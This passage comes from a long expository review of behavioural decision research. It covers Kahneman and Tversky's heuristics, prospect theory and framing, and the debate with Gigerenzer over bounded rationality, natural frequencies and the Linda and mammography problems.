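One defence of these answers is that people take the shorter statement to rule out the added detail, so that "bank teller" means a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman asked the doctors whether they had understood each symptom as the only one the patient had or as one among others. Of the 62 who answered, 60 said one among others. This makes the defence hard to sustain for the doctors, but it doesn't show how the students had read the sentences about Linda. Some rewordings of her problem reduced the error considerably.

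### What comes to mind, and where people start

The second heuristic in the 1974 article is availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone might estimate the risk of a heart attack in middle age by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. This generally works because common things are easier to remember, but so are famous ones. When Tversky and Kahneman read out lists of well-known men and women, listeners thought a list contained more people of whichever sex had the more famous names.

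In the best-known example, Kahneman and Tversky asked people whether more English words begin with R or have R as their third letter. Most chose the first, because it is easier to think of words by their initial letter, but R is more common in third place. When Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer repeated the task in 1998 with a wider range of letters, they did not find the bias that availability predicts. People's estimates broadly followed the true frequencies, although they overestimated the low ones and underestimated the high ones.

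Other evidence for availability doesn't depend on that study. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words of a given form they would expect to find in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for words with N as the sixth letter, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has N as its sixth letter. In a puzzle about choosing committees from ten people, the median guess was 70 possible committees of two, which are easier to imagine, and 20 of eight. The correct number is 45 in both cases, because choosing eight members is the same as choosing two people to leave out.

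The third heuristic is adjustment from an anchor. People often make an estimate by starting from some number and moving away from it, and they usually don't move far enough. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked them to say whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 per cent among those who had seen it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

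People can also supply their own anchor. One group of high-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group had the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from the result, and this anchor was higher when the larger numbers came first. Both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

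Tversky and Kahneman used anchoring to explain why plans tend to be too optimistic. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, with the marble put back each time. Most chose the second bet, although the chance of winning it is 0.9⁷, or 0.48. They seem to have started from 90 per cent and not adjusted down far enough. Similarly, a project that needs seven steps to go right, each with a 90 per cent chance, will more likely fail than succeed.

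### Prospect theory

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory as a better description of choice than expected utility theory. It can explain the paired choices in the Allais problem. Unlike expected utility theory, it assumes that people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of their total wealth. It also assumes that they multiply each value by a decision weight, which depends on the probability but isn't equal to it.

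The version that researchers now generally use comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. It applies the weights to the chance of doing at least as well, or as badly, as a given outcome, which prevents the theory from favouring a gamble that is plainly worse than another. For a gamble with only one possible prize or loss this makes no difference, and the value of a probability p of receiving x is w(p) × v(x). The value function is

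v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and
v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent of 0.88 means that each additional dollar matters a little less than the one before. The multiplier of 2.25 makes a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. The weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, the weights would equal the probabilities. With these lower values, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones.

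For a 5 per cent chance of winning $100, the weight w(0.05) is 0.132, more than two and a half times the true probability, and the value v(100) is 57.5. Their product is 7.57, which is also the value of receiving about $9.98 for certain, since 9.98^0.88 = 7.57. The theory therefore implies that a typical person would want about $10 for a gamble whose expected value is $5.

The numbers came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hour-long sessions choosing between gambles and certain amounts on a computer. From these choices, Tversky and Kahneman worked out the certain amount that each student found as good as each gamble. Four of the gambles show the pattern:

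| Gamble | Expected value | Amount implied by the formula | Students' median amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 |

The students paid a premium for a small chance of a win, as people do for lottery tickets, and to avoid a small chance of a loss, as they do for insurance. They preferred a smaller certain gain to a larger probable one, but chose to gamble when a loss was probable. Expected utility theory can account for people who like risk or people who dislike it, but it has difficulty with people who switch between the two depending on the probability and on whether they face a gain or a loss. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes. The formula fits three of the rows closely but underestimates the first, where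 the students liked the long shot even more than their fitted weights imply.

The weights also account for the Allais choices. On these figures, cutting a probability from 100 to 99 per cent lowers its weight by 0.088, about 17 times as much as the 0.005 drop from cutting it from 34 to 33 per cent. Researchers still dispute whether such weights reflect what people want or mistakes in handling probabilities.

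The basic pattern of choices has held up well. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and reported in 2020 that 94 per cent of the items replicated, though with somewhat smaller effects.

The size of loss aversion is less settled. When Tversky and Kahneman offered their students a coin toss with a possible loss of $100, the median student wanted a possible gain of $202 before accepting. This result is the usual basis for saying that losses weigh twice as much as gains. But their fitted formula, with its multiplier of 2.25 and separate weights for gains and losses, implies that the student would need about $274. The multiplier is therefore an estimate that depends on the rest of the model, not a direct measure of the gain people require for each dollar at risk.

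Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles. The average loss aversion coefficient was 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102, so the original estimate of 2.25 is somewhat too high. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this result with two earlier meta-analyses that found lower figures. One, of 17 studies of financial lotteries, found 1.31. The other, of 33 studies of how consumers choose brands, found 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the model.

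How common loss aversion is also depends on who takes part. In laboratory studies, mostly with students, 70 to 90 per cent of participants were loss averse. But in three surveys of representative samples of Americans, with 3,000 people in all and real money at stake, about half were willing to accept gambles with a possible loss and a negative expected value. Loss aversion is therefore common but far from universal, and an average loss aversion of about 2 describes the participants in the laboratory studies better than it describes people in general.

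### The same outcomes in different words

If people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, wording that moves the reference point should change their choices. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, told 152 students that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose to save 200 for certain.

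Another 155 students read the same story with different descriptions of the programmes. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programmes are the same as before, but now 78 per cent chose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman reported the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

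Prospect theory explains the reversal with the curve of the value function. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving all 600 is less attractive than saving 200 for certain. Losing 600 people feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-thirds chance of losing all 600 is less painful than losing 400 for certain. The theory doesn't predict which description people will adopt when nobody supplies one, and Tversky and Kahneman admitted in 1992 that they had no formal theory of framing.

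Different students answered the two versions of the disease problem, so none of them contradicted themselves. In another of the 1981 problems, 150 people did something closer to that. They made two choices together:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000;
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

Most people took the certain gain (84 per cent) and gambled on the loss (87 per cent), and 73 per cent did both. Together, those two choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the combined gambles to another 86 people, every one of them chose the better one.

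This is stronger evidence of error than the Allais problem, where a person can defend both answers by rejecting the independence axiom. Nobody chose the worse gamble in the combined version. The people in the first group hadn't rejected the rule that more money is better. They made the two decisions separately and didn't add them up, though the instructions encouraged them to.

### Answering an easier question

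Kahneman and Shane Frederick later proposed that many errors in judgment share a mechanism they called attribute substitution. A person who needs to judge something difficult instead judges something related that comes to mind more easily, and gives that answer. Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, use the Linda problem to explain it. Judging the probability that Linda is a bank teller takes some thought, whereas how well she fits the idea of a feminist bank teller is immediately obvious.

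A 1973 experiment had already provided good evidence for this. Kahneman and Tversky described a graduate student called Tom W. as intelligent, orderly, uncreative and not much interested in other people. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A second group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. A third group of 69 estimated what share of all graduate students was in each field.

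The likelihood rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the similarity rankings and −0.65 with the estimated shares. More than 95 per cent of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the third group had estimated humanities and education to be nearly three times as large as computer science. The psychology students relied on the description even though it supposedly came from personality tests Tom had taken at school, and they thought such tests would lead to a correct first guess only 23 per cent of the time.

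Substitution explains these rankings well, but some of the other findings less well. A number on a wheel of fortune doesn't answer an easier question about the United Nations. In the taxi problem, people may be substituting the witness's reliability for the probability they were asked about, but a psychologist would need independent evidence of this. Kahneman and Tversky had such evidence for Linda and Tom because they collected separate similarity ratings. Without it, a psychologist can easily name a substitute after seeing the answer.

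The proposal also needs an explanation of why people don't notice the substitution. In his Nobel lecture, revised as *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2003), Kahneman divided thinking into two kinds, System 1 and System 2, names he borrowed from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, and produces involuntary impressions. System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful, as when someone multiplies 17 by 258. It also checks what System 1 produces, but usually not very carefully.

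Kahneman used a puzzle of Frederick's as an example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone's first thought is 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Half of a group of Princeton students (47 of 93) and 56 per cent of a group at the University of Michigan (164 of 293) got it wrong. Kahneman inferred that these students hadn't checked their answer.

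Other experiments support the idea that checking takes effort. People trying to remember a string of digits are much more likely to answer another question with whatever comes to mind. Kahneman thought it "safe to predict" that a memory task would also increase mistakes on the bat-and-ball puzzle. He used the phrase "System 2 monitors the activities of System 1" as shorthand for such hypotheses about what happens when a person is distracted.

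Fast thinking can be good thinking on this account. Kahneman's examples include a chess master who sees a forced win while walking past a board, and an experienced nurse who notices early signs of heart failure. Long practice moves a skill from System 2 to System 1. Starmer and Sugden quote Kahneman's view that the main characteristic of people is "not that they reason poorly but that they often act intuitively".

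Here Kahneman's explanation differs from Simon's. Simon's chess player can't find the best move because there are too many positions to examine. A Princeton student can check the price of a ball in a few seconds, so a shortage of computing power doesn't explain the error. Checking few answers might still be reasonable if checking is tiring and first thoughts are usually right. The puzzle alone can't show whether the students were saving effort sensibly or being careless.

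## How did bounded rationality come to be read as irrationality?

In an essay on bounded rationality, Kahneman credited Simon with the idea and wrote that he and Tversky had tried "to obtain a map of bounded rationality". They did this by looking for the systematic biases that separate people's beliefs and choices from those of an ideally rational agent. Others had already drawn a harsher conclusion from the same experiments. Gigerenzer recalls a 1987 *Newsweek* article whose writer concluded that most people are "woefully muddled information processors". This harsher reading came partly from Kahneman and Tversky's own choice of words and partly from what economists did with their results.

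### Sins, violations and failures

*Rationality wars* (Hortal, 2025) lists the terms that Kahneman and Tversky used for people's mistakes. They wrote of "sins against the logic of statistical inference" in 1971, "errors of judgement" in 1974 and "violations" in 1979. In 1983 they named the usual answer to the Linda problem the conjunction fallacy, and in 1984 they wrote of "failures".

Some of these words are harsher than others. A mathematician can say that a choice violates an axiom without blaming anybody. "Sins" implies blame, as does "ludicrous", which Gigerenzer found in the same 1971 article. But that article was about research psychologists who trusted small samples too much, and their profession had committed them to the rules they were breaking. Kahneman and Tversky soon wrote in similar terms about everyone, and Hortal cites passages from 1973 and 1974 about "the human mind" and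 the "human condition".

Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that heuristics work. In 1973 they called the ease of remembering examples "an ecologically valid clue" to how common something is, because people usually recall frequent events more easily. They then immediately turned to the biases that result from relying on ease of recall.

Kahneman later rejected the harshest reading of his work. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) he wrote that "humans are not irrational". He also told Catherine Herfeld, who studies the methods of economics, that reasonable people can't be fully rational if rationality means complete coherence. He thought this standard was too demanding, because no mind can meet it, and too permissive, because it ignores things such as regret. Gigerenzer's complaint that Kahneman and Tversky always blamed the mind and never questioned the norm therefore fits the early articles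 better than Kahneman's later views.

Starmer and Sugden, two economists who knew Kahneman, argue that his real subject was intuitive judgments, which come to mind without deliberation. Natural selection and experience have shaped them, so they usually suit the decisions people normally face. On this account, even theories of reasoning that allow for limited reasoning power explain these judgments poorly.

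Kahneman differs from *Newsweek* in this respect. He thinks people could often work out a better answer but typically act on whatever they happen to notice at the time. He cites an experiment in which the economist John List asked traders to bid on two sets of baseball cards, the larger of which contained every card in the smaller. When separate groups bid on each set, the smaller set drew higher bids, but traders who saw both sets bid more for the larger one. No trader in the separate groups was inconsistent, since each saw only one set, but their bids depended heavily on what they had in front of them.

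### Errors that cancel out

Economists had their own reason to care whether people's errors followed a pattern. Richard Thaler, the American economist who did most to bring Kahneman and Tversky's work into his field, recalls in *Behavioral Economics* (2016) how economists often responded to Simon's idea that people satisfice. They said that people may miss the best choice, but if some go too high and others too low, the errors "wash out" in the total.

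An invented example shows why this reply is reasonable and where it fails. Suppose that 10,000 households would each do best to save 10 per cent of their income, but each misses by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The standard deviation of their average is only 5/√10,000, or 0.05 points, so the average household saves almost exactly 10 per cent. An economist who assumes that everyone saves the best amount will predict total savings very well. Now suppose that the households also share a tendency to save 3 points too little. The average falls to about 7 per cent, and including more households would not correct this.

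In his Nobel lecture, Thaler said that many economists were happy to accept bounded rationality because adding random error to a model didn't make them "break a sweat". Kahneman and Tversky's results were harder to accept because the errors had a direction. Thaler's example is that most Americans think more people die in gun homicides than in gun suicides, when there are nearly twice as many suicides. Murders get more publicity, so they come to mind more easily. A psychologist who knows that people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind can predict this mistake.

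Thaler also used chess to show that experts make mistakes. If both players always made the best move, every game would end the same way, but games between grandmasters don't. This is a good reply to economists who assume that experts behave as if they had solved the problem. But it doesn't show that the mistakes tend in a particular direction, so an economist could still treat them as noise. The gun-deaths example rules this out because the errors in it are systematic.

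Simon had never claimed that errors were random. His house-seller could do worse than the best strategy but never better, so the losses could not cancel out. Even random errors don't cancel for the people who make them. If the right savings rate is 10 per cent, a household that saves 5 per cent and one that saves 15 per cent are right on average, but both have missed it. The economists' reply defended their forecasts but did not show that anyone had chosen well.

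### From predictable to irrational

Thaler wanted economists to keep the theory of optimal choice. He tells his business students to follow expected utility in their own decisions, but thinks prospect theory is much better for predicting what people will choose. If expected utility is the right standard and people depart from it in the same direction, it is easy to call them irrational. In 1991 Thaler wrote that "mental illusions should be considered the rule rather than the exception". Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist, went further in a popular book, arguing that people are "not only irrational but predictably irrational".

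In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein jokingly compared people to Homer Simpson, the bumbling cartoon father. Two years later, Deutsche Bank's research department published an article asking whether people were more like Homer Simpson than the rational agent of economics. It listed 17 cognitive biases as possible causes of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2017 the bank agreed to pay $7.2 billion for misleading investors about the mortgage securities it had sold them. Gigerenzer tells this story to show how a company can use talk of bias to distract from its own conduct.

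Predictability doesn't by itself make an error irrational. People misjudge distances in fog in a predictable direction, but we don't usually call that irrational. A mistake that comes from a generally useful rule is, if anything, easier to defend than one that follows no rule. Ariely's phrase "predictably irrational" also implies that people should have done better. To support that claim, a researcher has to show that the norm applied to the problem and that people could have followed it.

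### Did others take over Simon's term?

Gigerenzer accuses two groups of taking over the term "bounded rationality". Economists, he says, used it for optimization under constraints, and researchers on cognitive bias used it "to mean the opposite, irrationality". He introduced the term "ecological rationality" in response. The charge against economists is well supported, since Simon himself had complained about economists such as Stigler.

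The charge against the psychologists is weaker, at least for Kahneman. In the essay that contains his "map", he credits Simon with replacing utility maximization by satisficing, so he knew what Simon had meant. He also describes people's judgments and choices as normally "skilled, unproblematic, and reasonably successful", which he would not have written if he thought bounded rationality meant irrationality. He says that Simon had thought of most of the ideas he and Tversky started with much earlier.

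Kahneman changed how researchers studied bounded rationality. He calls the rational-agent model "our starting point" and the main source of the hypotheses that he and Tversky set out to reject. Researchers who start there will describe people by how far they depart from the model, and their findings will be a collection of biases. Simon instead asked what his hungry creature needed and whether its rule would find enough food in its surroundings. When Kahneman describes his map of bounded rationality, he mentions only the gap between people and the model, not how well a rule fits the place where people use it.

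There is better evidence that the term was taken over in economics. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, quote a 1980 article in which Thaler wrote that "systematic, predictable differences" between normative models and behaviour occur because of what Simon called bounded rationality. They say that the heuristics-and-biases programme implicitly equated the term with irrationality. However, Thaler's sentence makes bounded rationality the cause of the errors, not another name for them.

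Later definitions are neutral too. Mullainathan and Thaler, in *Behavioral Economics*, use the term for the limited cognitive abilities that constrain people when they solve problems. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) treated "cognitive limitations" and "bounded rationality" as the same thing in its background paper on Thaler's Nobel prize.

These writers narrowed Simon's term more than they reversed it. For Simon, the limits of the mind and the structure of the environment together explained why a simple rule could make sense. The later definitions kept only the limits, and economists used those limits mainly to explain why people make errors. Simon had made this narrowing easier by sometimes describing the limits as a lack of wits.

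### Lopes and the rhetoric of irrationality

In *The rhetoric of irrationality* (1991), the psychologist Lola Lopes criticised the language of error. One of her complaints, according to Gigerenzer, was that Kahneman and Tversky carefully demonstrated errors but never described a heuristic working well. This is a fair criticism of their examples, although they did say that heuristics are usually effective. Kahneman's later essay partly answers it with the examples of a chess master and a nurse, but both are experts with years of practice.

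Lopes also asked why psychologists had seen people as fairly rational before 1970 and irrational afterwards. She suggested that researchers cited studies showing poor reasoning more than those showing good reasoning, and that the new experiments gave people no chance to learn. Few took up her criticism at the time, and she eventually left research for university administration.

Thirty years later, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, reported citation counts relevant to both suggestions. By August 2020, Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article had 15,159 citations in Scopus, while Peterson and Beach's 1967 review, which was much more favourable about human judgment, had 497. The Google Scholar counts were higher, at 37,331 and 1,165, but the ratio was about the same.

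Gigerenzer calls this citation bias. The counts alone can't prove it, since researchers may cite an article because it is original, easy to read or useful in another field, or because they disagree with it. The neglect is clearer in a well-known 1980 article by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel. She described the robustness and generality of the base-rate fallacy as "matters of established fact" without mentioning the many experiments in which people had given base rates too much weight. In a 1977 report she had dismissed that result as "a fluke of the paradigm", meaning the type of experiment used.

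### From poker chips to questionnaires

The experiments had indeed changed. In a typical study from the 1960s, Ward Edwards and his colleagues described two bags of 100 poker chips, one with 70 red and 30 blue and the other with the colours reversed. They chose a bag by tossing a coin and showed each participant 12 chips from it, one at a time. After every chip, the participant estimated the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag. After the last chip, the experimenter revealed which bag it was and began again with another pair of bags. One of these studies collected 480 estimates per person.

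By Bayes' rule, a sample with four more red chips than blue, such as eight and four, gives odds of (70/30)⁴, or about 30 to 1, that it came from the mostly red bag, a probability of 97 per cent. Participants' estimates usually moved in the right direction but not far enough.

Kahneman and Tversky turned this into a written problem in 1972. Their participants read about the whole sample at once and gave one answer. Kahneman enjoyed what he called the psychology of single questions, which involved finding "a single question that elicits a funny thought". He could hand out a questionnaire one day and analyse the answers early the next morning. Tversky had worked very differently as a student of Edwards. In a study they published in 1966, each of 24 participants sat at a machine for about an hour and made 1,000 predictions.

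Lejarraga and Hertwig compared the experiments that Peterson and Beach had reviewed with the 30 that Kahneman and Tversky reported between 1971 and 1973:

| Feature | Experiments in Peterson and Beach's review | Kahneman and Tversky's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Gave feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Included practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used physical objects such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
| Asked about people instead of objects | 3% | 78% |
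| Median number of answers per participant | 77.5 | 3 |

Lejarraga and Hertwig conclude that removing the chance to learn did much to make human thinking look error-prone. Hertwig has often worked with Gigerenzer, so this is not a neutral verdict, but they published their data, so anyone can check the comparison. The older experiments were not closer to daily life in every respect, since people seldom draw chips from bags but do read about risks in newspapers and on medicine packets. Lejarraga and Hertwig accept that both methods capture something real.

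The change of method can't be the whole explanation, because the older experiments also found errors. Edwards found that people revised their beliefs too little, but still wrote in 1961 that man "makes a fairly good" statistician. Kahneman and Tversky found that people ignored sample size, and concluded in 1972 that man "is not Bayesian at all". Edwards gave them credit for moving in the right direction, while Kahneman and Tversky asked whether people were using Bayes' rule at all. Someone could therefore read either set of results as near-success or as failure.

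### What the two framings predict

"Bounded irrationality" is only a label, with no known founding text. Ariely's phrase "predictably irrational" and the title of Neuhaus (2022), *Systematic Irrationality and the Emergence of Behavioral Economics*, come close. The label improves on "irrationality" alone by implying that the errors have limits and a pattern.

The two framings lead to different predictions about when errors will shrink. Simon's theory was too general to predict the results of particular experiments, so the predictions for bounded rationality below follow Gigerenzer's version, together with Simon's idea that people conserve mental effort.

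Kahneman and Thaler supplied the predictions for bounded irrationality. Kahneman argued that high stakes make people try harder without necessarily making them think of the right rule, and that people may use the extra effort to justify a choice they have already made. Thaler argued that critics can't count on both high stakes and practice to remove errors, because the more a decision matters, the less often people get to make it. A household may buy milk twice a week and soon learn how much it needs, but it chooses a house or a pension only a few times.

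| What changes | Bounded rationality | Bounded irrationality |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | Most errors disappear when the question is clear and gives information in a familiar form, such as numbers of people. | Errors shrink when the wording brings the right rule to mind, but people usually correct too little. |
| Practice with feedback | People learn rules that suit the task, and errors fall. | Practice helps with frequent decisions, but the most important ones come too rarely. |
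| Higher stakes | People think harder, and errors fall unless the problem is beyond them. | Errors change little. |
| Intelligence | It helps when a problem needs more computation, but not when the norm doesn't fit the problem. | More intelligent people catch more of their intuitive errors, but still make many. |
| Real-world cost | Breaking a coherence rule costs people little in the surroundings they know. | People lose money through systematic mistakes, for example in investing and selling houses. |

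## Do the errors disappear with a clearer question, practice or higher stakes?

In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) argued that the fault often lay in the question. He wrote that most of the famous errors don't violate probability theory, because the questions ask for the probability of a single event, such as Linda being a bank teller or one patient having a disease.

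Statisticians disagree about whether a single event has a probability. Frequentists define probability as the share of cases in a long series in which something happens, so it doesn't apply to a single toss or patient. Richard von Mises, a frequentist mathematician, wrote that the probability of a single event "has no meaning at all for us". Bayesians such as Savage define probability as a degree of belief, which a person can have about anything. Gigerenzer objected that Kahneman and Tversky had judged everybody by the Bayesian standard, under which von Mises would count as biased.

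This is a weak defence of the people in the experiments. Few of them can have had a view about the foundations of statistics, and a doctor has to decide how to treat a single patient. But Gigerenzer drew a prediction from it that doesn't depend on the philosophy. If people reason intuitively with counts, their errors should shrink when a researcher asks for counts.

He and two colleagues, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting, tried this with confidence judgements. They asked 80 people several hundred questions, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and had them rate how sure they were of each answer. On average, people were 67 per cent sure and got 52 per cent right, a gap that psychologists call overconfidence. After each set of 50 questions, the researchers also asked people how many they thought they had got right. The average guess was 52 per cent, almost exactly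 correct. In a second experiment, with 97 people, average confidence was 72 per cent and the average guess 52 per cent, while 56 per cent of answers were right.

Gigerenzer concluded that the illusion was gone, but people's confidence in each answer still didn't match their estimate of how many they had got right. Someone who is 67 per cent sure of each of 50 answers should expect 33 or 34 to be right, and these people expected 26. A Bayesian would call this a contradiction, while a frequentist would say that confidence isn't a probability and so can't conflict with a count. Even so, anyone who had bet on each answer at odds matching her confidence would have lost money. People evidently knew how well they were doing overall but didn't use that knowledge when they rated particular answers.

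### A hundred women like Linda

The Linda problem responds more strongly to counts. The German psychologist Klaus Fiedler told people that 100 women fitted Linda's description, then asked how many of them were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers active in the feminist movement. Gigerenzer set Fiedler's results beside the versions that Tversky and Kahneman had tried in 1983:

| Question | Researchers | People asked | Broke the conjunction rule |
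|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more probable? | Tversky and Kahneman | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each | Tversky and Kahneman | 119 | 82% |
| The same, but with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | Tversky and Kahneman | 75 | 57% |
| Which would you bet on to win $10? | Tversky and Kahneman | 60 | 56% |
| Rank the statements by probability | Fiedler | 44 | 91% |
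| How many out of 100 such women? | Fiedler | 44 | 22% |
| How many out of some other number? | Fiedler | 23 | 17% |

In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) put more weight on ordinary language. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "probable" in ways that include "plausible" and "having an appearance of truth", and in those senses the feminist bank teller is a good answer. He added that 20 to 50 per cent of participants seem to take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Others seem to read the longer statement as "if Linda is a bank teller, then she is a feminist". On his account, people who draw such inferences are using language intelligently, and psychologists who mark them wrong have ignored what the question was about.

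The argument that the question is ambiguous is better than the one about von Mises because researchers can test it by rewording the question. Asking people to bet removes the word "probable", and adding "whether or not" rules out the reading on which the bank teller isn't a feminist. Each change cut the error rate from 85 per cent to a little over half. Ambiguity therefore seems to account for a good part of the original errors, but most people still broke the rule. Neither version made both changes, which together might have reduced errors further.

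### The mammography problem

For base rates, the best-known demonstration is in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. Among women aged forty who take part in routine screening, 1 per cent have breast cancer. If a woman has it, the probability that her mammogram will be positive is 80 per cent. If she doesn't, the probability is 9.6 per cent. A woman has a positive mammogram. How likely is she to have cancer? By Bayes' rule,

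P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 0.078,

or about 7.8 per cent. When David Eddy put a problem of this kind to 100 doctors, 95 of them answered between 70 and 80 per cent.

The same facts look different as counts of 1,000 women:

| | Positive mammogram | Negative mammogram | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 95 | 895 | 990 |
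| All | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

Of the 103 women with a positive result, 8 have cancer, and 8 ÷ 103 is again about 7.8 per cent. The calculation now takes one addition and one division. It doesn't use the base rate separately, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect how few women have the disease. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people in her lifetime. To judge a new patient, she needs to remember only how many people with his symptom had the disease and how many didn't, and can forget the base rate.

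Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies. The groups have to keep the proportions in which they occur in the population. If a researcher instead tested 100 women with cancer and 100 without, she would get about 80 positives in the first group and 10 in the second. Those counts would wrongly suggest that a positive result means an 89 per cent chance of cancer (80 out of 90).

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems like this to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student worked on every problem twice, a week apart, in different versions. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the Bayesian figure, allowing for rounding, and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students answered 16 per cent of the problems correctly with probabilities and 46 per cent with natural frequencies. The researchers also tried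 shorter versions that gave only the figures for the final division, which in this problem are 8 and 103 in every 1,000 women, or 0.8 and 10.3 per cent. On these versions, 28 per cent of answers were correct with probabilities and 50 per cent with natural frequencies.

Some of the failures had little to do with ignoring base rates. The most common wrong method was to calculate only how often the disease and a positive test occur together, which is 0.8 per cent in the mammography problem. Students who did this used the base rate but left out the false alarms.

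In a second study, with 15 students, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replaced statements such as "the probability is 80 per cent" with statements such as "80 per cent of women". This made no difference, as the students reached the Bayesian answer by a valid method in 66 of 540 attempts with probabilities and 60 of 540 with percentages of people. A percentage of women is a frequency in von Mises's sense, so the change might have been expected to help if the mind thinks like a frequentist. The test was imperfect because the final question still asked about one woman. But the result fits the simpler explanation Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave in 1995, that natural frequencies make the calculation easier.

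### How much do natural frequencies help?

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found a much larger effect with the disease problem that most of the Harvard doctors and students had got wrong. In its original wording, 12 per cent of 25 Stanford undergraduates solved it, compared with 76 per cent of 50 who were given a version in counts. When another 25 first marked the sick people and the positive tests on a grid of 100 squares, 23 solved it. The new versions also stated that the test detects every case and that the people tested were a random sample, which the original had left out. Cosmides and Tooby tried other versions to separate the two changes and concluded that the counts explained most of the improvement.

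Later researchers have confirmed the direction of the effect, but its size varies. The table includes the medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, the managers in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* and the participants who read plain text in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*. The last row gives the averages from a meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs. They explained in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (2016) that they had set out to reconcile twenty years of research.

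| Who answered | Correct with probabilities or percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Salzburg students, 1995 | 16% | 46% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Readers of plain text in the study of trees | 6% | 42% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |
| Average of the meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that frequencies also helped doctors in all four diagnostic tasks tested, and that 46 per cent of the doctors' answers were Bayesian in that format.

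On average in the meta-analysis, natural frequencies multiply the number of correct answers by six, but three people in four still get the problem wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people turn the counts back into probabilities before they calculate. Others may struggle with the numbers. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, studied 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

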